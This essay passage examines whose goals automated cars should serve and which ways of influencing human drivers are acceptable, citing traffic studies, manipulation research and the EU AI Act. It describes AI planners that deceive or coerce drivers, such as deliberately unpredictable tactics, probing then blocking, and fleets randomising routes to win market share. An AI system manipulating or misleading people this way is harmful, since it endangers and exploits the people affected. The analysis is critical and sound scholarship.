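The lowest possible average travel time is 1.6 minutes shorter than the average before, but the 403 people on route B travel 2.4 minutes longer than they did. Any one of them could save nearly 7 minutes by going back to route A. An operator who controlled 403 automated cars could keep them on B, but the people in those cars would have the longer trips.

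In *Altruistic Autonomy*, Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues (2018) studied how much traffic would improve if people in automated cars accepted slower trips. They described each rider by the longest trip the rider would accept, as a multiple of the quickest available. In their model, human drivers accept only the quickest.

They prove that even a tiny amount of altruism can greatly shorten trips in some networks. For example, take three roads that need 10, 10.5 and 60 minutes when clear, and suppose the first two have just enough room for everyone. Selfish drivers use the second road only if the first is no faster, so the first has to jam until it also takes 10.5 minutes. A jammed road carries fewer cars, so some drivers have to use the third road. The first two then jam until all three take 60 minutes. If the riders on the second road accept a trip 5% longer than the quickest, nobody needs the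 third road and everyone arrives in about 10 minutes.

The main result, a fourfold cut in average delay, comes from a simulation of two residential roads about 1.3 and 3.1 km long, with half of the cars automated. Dividing the reported totals by the number of cars gives an average trip of about 495 seconds in a badly jammed selfish equilibrium, 226 seconds in the best selfish equilibrium, and 114 seconds when riders accept trips that take up to 2.5 times as long as the quickest one. More than half of the reduction comes from moving from the jammed selfish equilibrium to the best one, which requires no altruism. In a second simulation with four roads, altruism reduced delay by only 14 to 16% compared with the best selfish equilibrium.

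In the two-road case, riders on the longer road take about 226 seconds, the same as everyone takes in the best selfish equilibrium, while everyone else takes roughly 90. Nobody is worse off than in that equilibrium, but riders on the longer road can see that the other road is over two minutes faster.

Bıyık and colleagues suggest that riders might accept longer trips in exchange for lower fares. If so, "altruism" overstates the riders' motive. Sadigh describes later work on a ride-hailing service that learns how people trade time against money and sets a price for each route. The cars would then serve the goals of whoever sets the prices. Bıyık and colleagues call this party a "social planner" and acknowledge that it could calculate a good equilibrium without knowing how to reach it.

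### Fleets with different goals

A fleet operator's goals may differ from a social planner's. In the two-route model by Jamróz and colleagues, human drivers had 200 days to settle into a routine before some of the cars became a centrally controlled fleet. The operator could try to minimize travel time for its own cars, for the human drivers or for everyone. It could also try to delay the human drivers, with or without a limit on the travel time this added for its own cars.

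In the simulation, a small selfish fleet benefits but leaves the human drivers worse off. These drivers have personal tastes and imperfect estimates of travel time, so some stay on the slower route, while the operator sends all its cars by the faster one. Once the fleet exceeds about 25% of all cars, its cars delay each other so much that the operator does better by sending some by the slower route. Both groups then benefit, the human drivers more than the fleet. A selfish fleet that included every car would send about 60% by route A, the split with the lowest average in the table above.

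Akman, Psarou and colleagues ran a similar test in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025), using the street map of Csömör, a small town in Hungary. They simulated 1,200 drivers, each choosing among three routes, and replaced 377 of them with automated cars that learned separately, without a central operator. All the automated cars in a run had the same kind of reward. The table shows how much faster (+) or slower (−) trips became.

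| What each automated car's reward counts | Automated cars | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own time (selfish) | +4.57% | −0.70% | +0.96% |
| Its own time and other automated cars' | +4.28% | −0.71% | +0.86% |
| Its own time, plus a bonus for delaying humans | +4.59% | −0.75% | +0.93% |
| Its own time and everyone's average | +4.21% | −0.66% | +0.87% |
| Everyone's average only (altruistic) | −23.06% | +0.27% | −7.06% |
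| Only a bonus for delaying humans (malicious) | −36.29% | −5.43% | −15.12% |

Human drivers lose little time in the first four rows. These trips take between 0.7 and 3.2 minutes on clear roads, so a 0.7% loss is probably a second or two. Each figure is also an average of only three runs. Some groups of human drivers slowed down while others were unaffected or went faster, depending on where they were going.

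The altruistic cars made the average trip 7% longer, even though their reward counted everyone equally. This is probably because one car's route barely changes an average over hundreds of cars, so a car that learns by trial and error can hardly tell a good choice from a bad one. Adding the car's own travel time to the reward gives it a much clearer signal. In the two-route model, the fleet with the same goal did reach the lowest average travel time once it was large enough, but its operator controlled all its cars at once and knew exactly what the human drivers were about to do.

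### When selfish cars help other drivers

Whose goals automated cars serve would matter less if selfish cars also helped everyone else. Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, report that this can happen, and call it collective rationality. They simulated a three-lane ring road 1 km long on which 25, 50 or 75% of the cars were automated. A learning controller chose when each automated car changed lanes, with a reward equal to that car's own speed minus a penalty for each lane change.

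The benefit comes from grouping the automated cars, as in the earlier scheme for sorting cars into lanes. Chen and colleagues assume that an automated car follows another automated car at 1 second and a human driver at 1.25 seconds, while human drivers stay 1.5 seconds behind any car. With four automated and four human-driven cars on a ring, the gaps add up to 11 seconds if the two types alternate and 10.25 if the automated cars travel together, which frees about 7% of the road. In the simulation, the automated cars changed lanes less and gradually gathered in certain lanes, while the human drivers changed lanes more to get around them. Each lane's maximum flow rose by 90 to 130 vehicles an hour. By fitting an earlier game model to the results, Chen and colleagues estimate that human drivers received about 65% of the gain.

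Chen and colleagues use "benefits for all" loosely, counting a scenario as a success if each group's average speed is no more than 4% (up to 1.5 mph) below what it was without the learning controller. A 1% allowance was enough for human drivers, so only the automated cars sometimes lost a noticeable amount of speed. In those cases, their owners would have been better off with ordinary lane-changing software.

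The cars were also not purely selfish, because the designers included the lane-change penalty partly for its effect on surrounding traffic. They say the penalty is one of the reasons the grouping works. The result also depends on all the automated cars sharing one company's controller and on roads not being fully congested, since Chen and colleagues left out the densest traffic. The baseline is automated cars that change lanes by standard rules, so the result does not show that human drivers gain when automated cars first arrive. It does show that selfishness need not be harmful when cars save space by staying together, which is a narrower claim than the title suggests.

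### The owner or occupant as principal

The simplest arrangement is for a car to serve the person who paid for it or is riding in it. That person is present, bears much of the risk in a crash and can stop the car. People already expect this of the cars they own, and few would buy one that might make them late for a stranger's benefit. This arrangement also makes it clear whom to blame if the car drives badly.

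But an owner who cares only about their own trip will switch off the wave damping and won't notice the harm to the drivers behind. Commercial cruise control, for example, serves the buyer but can amplify every slowdown for the people following. The simulated fleets suggest that selfish routing does little harm on average, at least in a small town, but the people it harms get nothing in return. The owner may also not be the occupant. A robotaxi passenger chooses the destination, while the company that owns the car decides how it gets there.

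### The road authority as principal

Road authorities already set speed limits and decide who has to stop at a junction. They answer to elected governments and can see the whole network. On I-24, the learned speed-limit controller operates on behalf of the transport department, whose rules can override the controller's output.

An authority could use cars in a similar way. *Control, Learning, and Optimization Methods for Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems in Transportation* (Cassandras, Johansson and Malikopoulos, 2025) describes a simulation in which a controlled car slows well before it reaches a jam caused by an accident. Traffic behind the car becomes a little denser, fewer vehicles join the jam, and total travel time falls. An owner would have little reason to volunteer, but an authority could require it or pay for it.

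Tolls are another option. In *Analyzing and Influencing Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, Lazar (2021) warns that replacing human-driven cars with automated ones can increase total delay, even if the automated cars use road space better, because people still choose routes selfishly. Lazar studies tolls that would correct this.

In the two-route example, a toll can shorten the average trip and still leave every driver worse off. If everyone values time equally, a toll on route A worth 6.7 minutes produces the lowest average travel time. A driver on A then spends 12.1 minutes on the road and pays the toll, for a total equivalent to 18.8 minutes, while a driver on B spends 18.8 minutes on the road. Both are worse off than at the original 16.4 minutes. If the authority returns the money in equal shares, each driver gets back the equivalent of 4 minutes, and everyone's total falls to 14.8.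 Drivers therefore benefit only if the authority returns most of the money or spends it on something they value as much, and an agency with a tight budget might not.

An authority may also lack the expertise to direct learning cars, a point *Collaboration Between the City and Machine Learning Community is Crucial* makes in its title. In the paper's 2025 simulation, a single learning car barely affects the human drivers around it, so cities may have some time to prepare before fleets become large.

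### Everyone on the road, by adding up gains and losses

Adding up everyone's gains and losses counts a minute of a stranger's time the same as a minute of the owner's, so nobody has to decide which group should come first. By this measure, the control should clearly stay on in the example of the 25 cars, because it saves drivers a net 60 seconds.

However, a sum does not show who loses. Jamróz and colleagues therefore report an "equity gap", the standard deviation of all drivers' travel times on a given day. In the two-route example, the gap is zero when everyone takes 16.4 minutes and about 3.3 minutes when the average is lowest. If drivers took turns on route B, the burden would even out over a few weeks, but the equity gap would not reflect this because it is calculated for one day at a time.

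Cassandras and colleagues propose a broader measure, the Mobility Equity Metric. It starts with an index $\varepsilon_i$ for each neighbourhood $i$, which counts the services that people can reach from there within a set time by walking, cycling, public transport or car. Hospitals and schools weigh more than cafés, and expensive ways of travelling count for less where incomes are low. The metric then compares neighbourhoods, weighted by their populations $p_i$:

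$$\text{MEM}=1-\frac{\sum_i\sum_j p_i\,p_j\,|\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j|}{2\left(\sum_i p_i\right)\left(\sum_i p_i\varepsilon_i\right)}$$

The score is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so a score of 1 means equal access. Two neighbourhoods of equal size with indexes of 1 and 3 would score 0.75. Among 12 large US cities, scores ranged from 0.577 in Chicago to 0.737 in Phoenix.

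This metric could reveal a routing scheme that always sends slow traffic through the same poor district. It would barely change if a controlled car delayed its owner by a minute, because a minute rarely changes which services someone can reach. It also measures only inequality, so a scheme that halved every neighbourhood's access would leave the score unchanged. For controlled cars, it would be more useful to publish each group's gains and losses (owners, followers, people in other lanes) next to the total.

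There is also a technical difficulty with cars that try to maximize the sum. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, define an altruistic car as one that counts its own travel time plus the delay it adds for others on the same road:

$$\ell(x)+x\,\ell'(x)$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the travel time with $x$ cars on the road and $\ell'(x)$ is how much each extra car adds to it. With 755 drivers on route A, another car there takes 16.4 minutes and adds 22.8 minutes to the other drivers' combined travel time. On route B, it also takes 16.4 minutes but adds only 2.8 minutes for the others. An altruistic car therefore takes B. If every car chooses its route this way, total travel time is as low as possible.

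If only some cars are altruistic, total travel time can be higher than if all were selfish. The formula takes everyone else's route as given, so it misses the delay that results when selfish drivers change routes in response. Hill and Brown prove that altruistic cars can't increase total travel time if both kinds of driver can use every route and the network consists only of roads joined end to end or side by side. The two-route example meets these conditions, but most city street grids do not. On networks that don't meet them, altruistic cars might increase travel time, and ruling that out requires studying the particular network.

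A car could instead treat everyone on the road as a principal and combine their instructions. It would then need a rule for settling disagreements, and people would learn to exploit it. If the car gave way to whoever reported being in the greatest hurry, for example, people would soon exaggerate their hurry. Charging for priority discourages such exaggeration but gives more influence to people with more money.

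### A fleet operator bound by rules

A company with thousands of cars can coordinate them in ways that separate owners cannot, such as by offering cheaper rides to people who take the slower route. A regulator can also inspect one company's records much more easily than thousands of private cars. A large operator also bears more of the congestion that its own cars cause, which is why bigger selfish fleets did less harm in the two-route model.

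A company may care more about gaining customers than about travel times. Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling (2025), in *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos*, model an operator that wants as many drivers as possible to join its fleet and stop choosing their own routes. They find that when people differ in how much they like automated driving, the operator's best strategy may be to vary its routes at random from day to day.

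The operator can make driving independently unattractive by making it unpredictable. Suppose it can jam either of two roads each morning, so that one takes 30 minutes and the other 10. Independent drivers don't know which road is jammed, so they average 20 minutes and have to allow 30 to be sure of arriving on time. The operator, which does know, can put a reluctant customer on the clear road nine days in ten, for an average of 12 minutes. It can give the jammed road more often to customers who enjoy automated driving and don't mind an average of 25.

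This result comes from a mathematical model with one origin and one destination, and a real operator would risk a public scandal. *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (2026) extends the model to several fleets, with drivers who also consider how credible each fleet's offer is, and suggests that random routing may still benefit fleets even when they compete.

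Operators can also harm other drivers without trying to. Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski (2025), in *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong*, simulate 15 vehicles, 10 of them automated, that all take the same route through a junction with adaptive traffic lights. No car would arrive sooner by switching to the other route alone. When three automated cars switch together, the lights adapt to them and all three arrive sooner, but other drivers lose time and total travel time rises. To find such groups, an operator would need to know every vehicle's departure time and destination and how the signals work, but Psarou and colleagues think a large company could do it by running simulations overnight.

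A rule against deliberately delaying other drivers would not cover those three cars, because each is taking a quicker route. Regulators would have to limit the effects instead, for example by capping how much a fleet may increase the average or the day-to-day variation of other people's travel times. To enforce such a cap, they would need the company's routing records and a reliable estimate of traffic without the fleet. Even the Nashville researchers did not have such an estimate for their own test.

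Wave damping needs less regulation than routing because it probably delays the owner by seconds rather than minutes. A road authority could set the goal, offer owners a small toll discount for taking part, and let them switch the control off at any time. If many owners switched it off, that would mean the discount was too small or the car was more annoying to ride in than its designers had realized.

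## Which ways of influencing drivers are acceptable

An owner who dislikes wave damping can switch it off, but the driver behind cannot. Some people would say this is acceptable because nobody needs permission to drive smoothly, while others would object that a car should not plan someone else's behaviour.

### Ordinary driving, or using people

Sagheb and colleagues consider it inevitable that robots influence the people around them. If an automated car always merges aggressively, nearby drivers may become defensive, and if it always yields, they may learn to drive aggressively around it. Designers can only choose which kind of influence the car has. People leave long gaps in heavy traffic without asking permission, and the trained driver on the ring track smoothed traffic in much the same way as the computer did. On this view, software needs no special permission to smooth traffic if it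 drives lawfully and safely. Experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) gave smoother traffic and lower fuel use as reasons for how an automated car should drive, along with courteous, non-threatening behaviour that earns trust.

However, people would object to plenty of lawful driving. For example, it is probably legal on many roads to slow down slightly in front of someone until they give up and change lanes. One driver can do this to a few people a day, but a company could install software that does it in thousands of cars. Automated cars can't avoid influencing other drivers, but that doesn't make every kind of influence acceptable, just as people can't avoid influencing their friends' opinions but still shouldn't lie to them.

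The opposite view objects to how the car chooses its actions. A planner that edges the car over because its model predicts that a driver will brake is using that driver's caution to achieve its objective. Kant's rule is that we should never treat people merely as means. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives a similar reason for banning some manipulative AI, which is to stop systems from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". Some engineering papers describe drivers in a way that invites this criticism. Wang and colleagues call drivers "egocentric, even subconsciously", and give this as one reason why merely communicating with them is fruitless and a car should influence them physically instead.

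But considerate driving also depends on prediction. Someone who brakes early for a red light because the car behind is too close is predicting how that driver will react and using the prediction to protect them. A car that made no such predictions would be more dangerous. Kant's rule also only forbids treating people *merely* as means. A taxi passenger uses the driver as a means of getting home, but the driver has agreed to it.

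The surrounding drivers have not agreed to be influenced, so a reasonable substitute for consent is to consider whether the influence would still work if they knew about it. The long gaps that some cars on I-24 leave to damp waves would still work if every commuter knew their purpose, though more people might cut in. But drivers would stop giving way to a car if they knew it only appeared willing to hit them. This suggests that neither view correctly separates acceptable from unacceptable influence, because the difference depends on how the car uses its prediction.

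### Tests from research on manipulative AI

Most research on manipulation by AI concerns chatbots and recommender systems. Even there, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four concepts that a definition might use (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) but does not offer a single definition.

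A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward during training. One way to find such an incentive is to trace the chain of causes from the system's actions to its reward and see whether it passes through a person. In the wave-smoothing controller from Nashville, the chain runs from the car's acceleration to the followers' speeds, then to their fuel use, then to the reward. The designers intended this incentive, but a car rewarded only for its own progress has one too, since it arrives sooner if other people yield.

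Carroll and colleagues say designers could hide an incentive to influence people by having the system plan with a deliberately wrong model, in which its actions don't affect them. Planners that treat other drivers as moving obstacles already work this way. But forbidding every system with such an incentive would rule out nearly everything in mixed-autonomy research, including much that seems harmless.

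Intent is narrower. Carroll and colleagues count a behaviour as intended if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour serves an objective. One definition they review, which Ashton based on criminal law, has four conditions:

- The system could have acted differently.
- It can observe the result.
- It foresees that its action will cause the result.
- The result benefits the system.

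A nested planner, which predicts a driver's reply to each possible action, meets all four conditions. The wave-smoothing network fails the second because none of its inputs describes the cars behind the automated car. By this definition, the network doesn't intend its main effect, although its designers do. Carroll and colleagues stress that talking about a system's intent does not excuse the people who built it, and for cars, the designers' intent seems more useful to examine.

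Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change what they do or think. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. Covertness is harder to apply on a road, because a driver may see a car slow down without knowing that a computer is driving, or may know that but not know the computer's objective. Carroll and colleagues leave open which kind of ignorance matters. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

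A driver can also be aware of an influence without agreeing to it. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. They cite a definition of coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable choice. Coercion doesn't impair a person's reasoning, because it relies on the person sensibly taking that choice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, in which people change their minds only if the evidence survives their scrutiny. A car that moves into someone's lane offers no evidence to scrutinize, so rational persuasion is seldom realistic between two cars.

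Whether an influence harms drivers depends on what it is compared with, so harm is a less simple test of acceptability than it seems. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms people if they would have been better off overall without it. Suppose a trip takes 20 minutes behind a wave-damping car. It would take ten seconds less behind an attentive person and 30 seconds more behind a car on ordinary adaptive cruise control. The wave-damping car harms the driver if the baseline is the attentive person, and helps if the baseline is the car on cruise control. The designers usually choose the baseline, and that choice is partly a value judgement.

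On roads, it also matters whether a driver can opt out and who gains. The usual way to opt out is to change lanes. If one car in 25 is a controlled vehicle, a driver who changes lanes will probably end up behind an ordinary car, but if most cars ran the same software, changing lanes would achieve little. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots, points out that an influence can be good for the population yet paternalistic towards the individual. A driver who loses a minute so that 50 others can save two seconds each might reasonably find the influence paternalistic, even though drivers save time overall.

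### Five cases

The table applies all six tests to four driving techniques and a posted speed limit. Intent here means the designers' intent.

| Case | Incentive and intent | Covert? | Possible harm to the driver | Can the driver opt out? | Who gains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a gap to damp a wave | Both | Yes, the driver sees the gap but not its purpose | Usually a few seconds' delay | Yes, if there is another lane | Mostly drivers further back |
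| Edging over to make a driver yield | Both | Partly, though the manoeuvre itself is obvious | Delay, and a crash if the driver isn't looking | Yes, by closing the gap, at some risk | The car that merges |
| Provoking a driver to learn a preference, then blocking | Both | Yes | Delay and crash risk | Partly, but the car is trying to limit the choice | Possibly the driver, possibly traffic |
| Changing tactics so that drivers can't adapt | Both | Yes, by design | Slower trips, possibly crash risk | No, preventing this is the purpose | Whoever set the car's goal |
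| Posting a speed limit | Both | No, though drivers may not know that software chose the number | Delay, or a fine | Not legally, though many drivers ignore it | Everyone, if crashes fall |

Incentive and intent distinguish designed influence from accidental influence, such as a cruise control that amplifies slowdowns, but they don't determine whether influence is acceptable, since accidental influence can do more harm. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a tutoring program that orders maths exercises to help students learn would then count as manipulation, even if the students had asked for it. So would every speed-limit sign, since it is meant to influence drivers.

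A speed limit sign makes its purpose clear, but the law requires drivers to obey it. By Carroll and colleagues' distinction, the limit even coerces drivers who don't accept it. A wave-damping car doesn't disclose why it keeps a gap, but drivers can opt out. People should therefore prefer the sign if they put openness first and the car if they put freedom first.

Most people nevertheless consider speed limits legitimate. I think this is because a public authority sets the limit under published rules, it applies to everyone on that stretch, and voters and courts can challenge it. The six tests leave these conditions out, and none of them would hold if a private company used its cars to slow nearby traffic to the same speed. Cassandras and colleagues say that research on traffic control has mostly ignored how people feel when asked to follow a recommended route or speed limit, so there is little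 evidence on whether drivers see the matter this way.

Opening a gap seems acceptable without each driver's consent if the gap is safe and the operator publishes what the cars are doing. Publishing this would make the influence much less covert and, as far as anyone knows, would reduce its benefit only a little.

**Edging over.** Tests for manipulation mostly miss what is wrong with a bad merge. The driver can see exactly what is happening, and the problem is that the only alternative to yielding may be a crash. That is closer to coercion, and engineers can measure it. If a car enters a lane at a distance $d$ ahead of a driver and travels slower by $\Delta v$, the driver must brake at about

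$$\frac{\Delta v^2}{2d}$$

to avoid hitting it, ignoring reaction time. At 5 m/s slower and 25 m ahead, this is 0.5 m/s², which is hardly noticeable. At 5 m ahead it is 2.5 m/s², well above the 1.67 m/s² that Treiber and colleagues used for comfortable braking. The first leaves the driver time to refuse, for instance by changing lanes, and the second does not. People merge in busy traffic by edging over all the time, so it would be odd to forbid it to automated cars, but a designer could require the car to back off whenever the driver doesn't respond.

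**Provoking and blocking.** Wang and colleagues' planner blocks a driver only after probing suggests that the driver wants to go faster. They defend this by arguing that the driver benefits by ending up in the faster lane. If only results matter, the technique might be acceptable.

The driver still bears the burden of an experiment they know nothing about, though, and somebody else has decided that they should change lanes. A simpler option is to hold a steady speed and let the driver decide whether to overtake. Blocking seems hard to justify when that would be enough. Probing might be acceptable if it stayed within normal speed changes and was safe even when the driver was distracted, but as the earlier simulations showed, a planner's usual reward for avoiding crashes doesn't guarantee this.

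**Changing tactics.** Covertness, harm and drivers' limited ability to opt out all count against this method. In their earlier paper, Sagheb and colleagues write that designers usually try to make a robot's intentions clear, but they propose making them unclear so that the robot keeps its influence, and say that robots "may *mislead* humans". On a public road, keeping a driver unsure whether the car will try to avoid a collision would amount to a threat.

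Some unpredictability is easier to defend. If automated cars always give way, other drivers may learn to take advantage of them, so a car that sometimes insists on its right of way would be protecting its passengers. Sagheb and colleagues also give the example of a car that keeps other drivers below the speed limit. The aim seems good, but drivers who have found a way around the car have made it fairly clear that they don't want its influence. If the car then changes tactics to stop them, it is enforcing a rule that nobody authorized it to enforce, when a sign could do the same job openly. The experiments were worth doing because they show how such a system might behave, but I would not want the method used on real roads.

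### Research on people who never signed up

All participants in Sagheb and colleagues' driving-simulator and drone studies gave written consent under university guidelines. They risked losing points or, at worst, encountering a small drone. The drivers who followed the test cars in Nashville were in real traffic and gave no comparable consent, although the influence on them was much milder.

US research rules protect "human subjects". By the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher does either of two things:

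1. obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person, and then uses or analyses it
2. obtains, uses or analyses private information that can identify the person

The *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (Federal Register, 2017) defines intervention to include "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment" for research purposes. The current version is a joint policy of the Department of Health and Human Services and other federal departments, and it covers research that they conduct or support. Federal agencies funded the Nashville tests.

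In my unofficial reading, the commuters behind the test cars probably fit the first part of the definition. The car ahead is part of a driver's environment, researchers changed its speed for research purposes, and cameras recorded how the driver responded. Making the data anonymous would not change this, because only the second part requires information that can identify someone. After the test, Vanderbilt University's *Real world research reducing human caused traffic jams* (2023) described the preliminary result as one car's influence on the "speed and driving behavior" of those around it.

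An ethics board could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers studied traffic, and their results are averages over many vehicles, so the board might decide that they had collected information about vehicles, not individuals. It might also see little difference between a test car and any other cautious driver. I find these arguments less convincing for an experiment designed to change how people drive than for one that only filmed them.

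Neither of the two exemptions that look relevant seems to fit. The first, set out in Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions*, covers harmless behavioural experiments in which researchers collect adults' responses in words or by audiovisual recording. Camera footage might qualify, but the exemption applies only if the person "prospectively agrees" to the intervention, and the commuters did not. The second, quoted in UNC's *Final (Revised) Common Rule*, covers federally supported projects that study or improve public benefit or service programs. The project was testing cruise control, and it would be a stretch to call that a study of a service program, even though a highway is a public service in the everyday sense.

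Even so, the rules do not necessarily require researchers to get consent from every commuter. Ethics boards can waive consent for some low-risk studies that would otherwise be impractical, and a test on a busy highway is an obvious candidate. Someone outside the research team must still examine the risks and the reasons for not asking before a waiver is granted.

No available source states whether an ethics board reviewed the highway tests. McQuade and colleagues describe the drivers, police escort, safety briefing and funding of the 2021 test, but don't mention an ethics review or the consent of surrounding drivers. A board may well have approved the tests, granted a waiver or decided that the rules did not apply. The researchers could clarify this in one sentence, and future papers on similar tests should state whether there was an ethics review.

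### Public notice and cameras

The public got some warning. Vanderbilt University's *World’s largest open-track traffic experiment being conducted in Nashville Nov. 14–18* (2022), published shortly before the larger test, listed the road, the dates, the hours (5 to 10:30 a.m.), the three car models and the funders. It also explained that one car had changed how the other 20 drove in an earlier closed-track test. A commuter who read it carefully could work out that the test cars might influence their own driving.

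The notice didn't tell people how to avoid the cars or whom to contact with a complaint. There is no evidence of how many commuters saw it, and a notice on a university's news page probably reaches few of them. Signs at the on-ramps would have reached nearly everyone. They might have changed how people drove, but researchers could account for this by leaving the signs up whether the control was on or off.

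Researchers could also ask a sample of commuters afterwards whether they minded. Carroll and colleagues similarly suggest that a company running a recommender system ask people how they want it to influence them, and later whether they approve of the change. If most drivers on I-24 said they were happy to follow a wave-damping car, that would be much better evidence of acceptability than the argument that all driving influences others, although the majority's approval would not count as consent from those who said no.

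Privacy seems a smaller problem. Jonathan Sprinkle, one of the researchers, told CiTTi Magazine that the I-24 cameras follow cars without capturing number plates or the people inside, and that the system is not meant to enforce speed limits or track individual vehicles. The state transport department owns and operates it. This description comes from the project, not an outside audit, but the published data support part of it. The recorded vehicle paths are broken up, which makes them harder to use for research but also makes it hard to trace a person's journey.

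People might object to a car that deliberately slows them down even if nobody learns their names, so anonymity doesn't settle the question of consent.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright. The ban has been in force since 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator. It wouldn't have covered a test in Tennessee, but similar cars may one day drive in Europe. The European Commission lists four conditions in its guidelines, which are not binding, and the ban applies only if all four are met:

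1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

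Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are so high, the Commission wants regulators to interpret the ban narrowly.

Under the guidelines, which cite Carroll and colleagues on this point, the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training, even if no human intended it to. This could matter for planners like Sadigh's, which produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. The ban does not cover merely incidental manipulation, as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions against significant harm.

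This is again my own reading of how the four conditions apply to driving. Opening a gap almost certainly falls outside the ban, since it deceives nobody, leaves the driver free to decide and causes little harm. With a posted speed limit, drivers can see what they are being asked to do. Edging over might cause significant harm if it led to a crash, but the driver can see the car and understand the choice, so the third condition would be hard to meet.

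Probing and blocking are less clear cases. The Commission says an informed decision requires knowing the available options and how the system might affect one's behaviour. A driver who doesn't know that the car ahead is blocking them on purpose lacks some of that knowledge. Manipulative techniques can also exploit "situational factors" that make people easier to influence, and being stuck behind a slow car might be one. But a short delay is not significant harm in any ordinary sense, so the ban would probably apply only if the manoeuvre made a crash reasonably likely.

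The method that keeps drivers unsure whether a car will avoid a collision comes closest to falling under the ban. It is meant to mislead drivers, it works by impairing their ability to predict what will happen, and a wrong guess could cause serious injury. If a company sold cars that did this, a regulator would have a plausible case against it.

A fixed formula such as FollowerStopper may not count as an AI system under the Act, so the law could treat it differently from a neural network that drives the same way. The Act also leaves much of the regulation of AI in vehicles to separate vehicle-safety law, which might put some driving systems outside the ban.

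The Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Under this exemption, the Commission says, developers may experiment with techniques that could count as manipulative in a consumer product. A simulator study like Sagheb and colleagues' would therefore be exempt, while a test on a European motorway would have to comply with the ban or use one of the Act's special arrangements for real-world tests. Those arrangements can require informed consent from the people "participating in the testing". The hired drivers would clearly be participants, but I don't think the wording settles whether the commuters behind them would be too.
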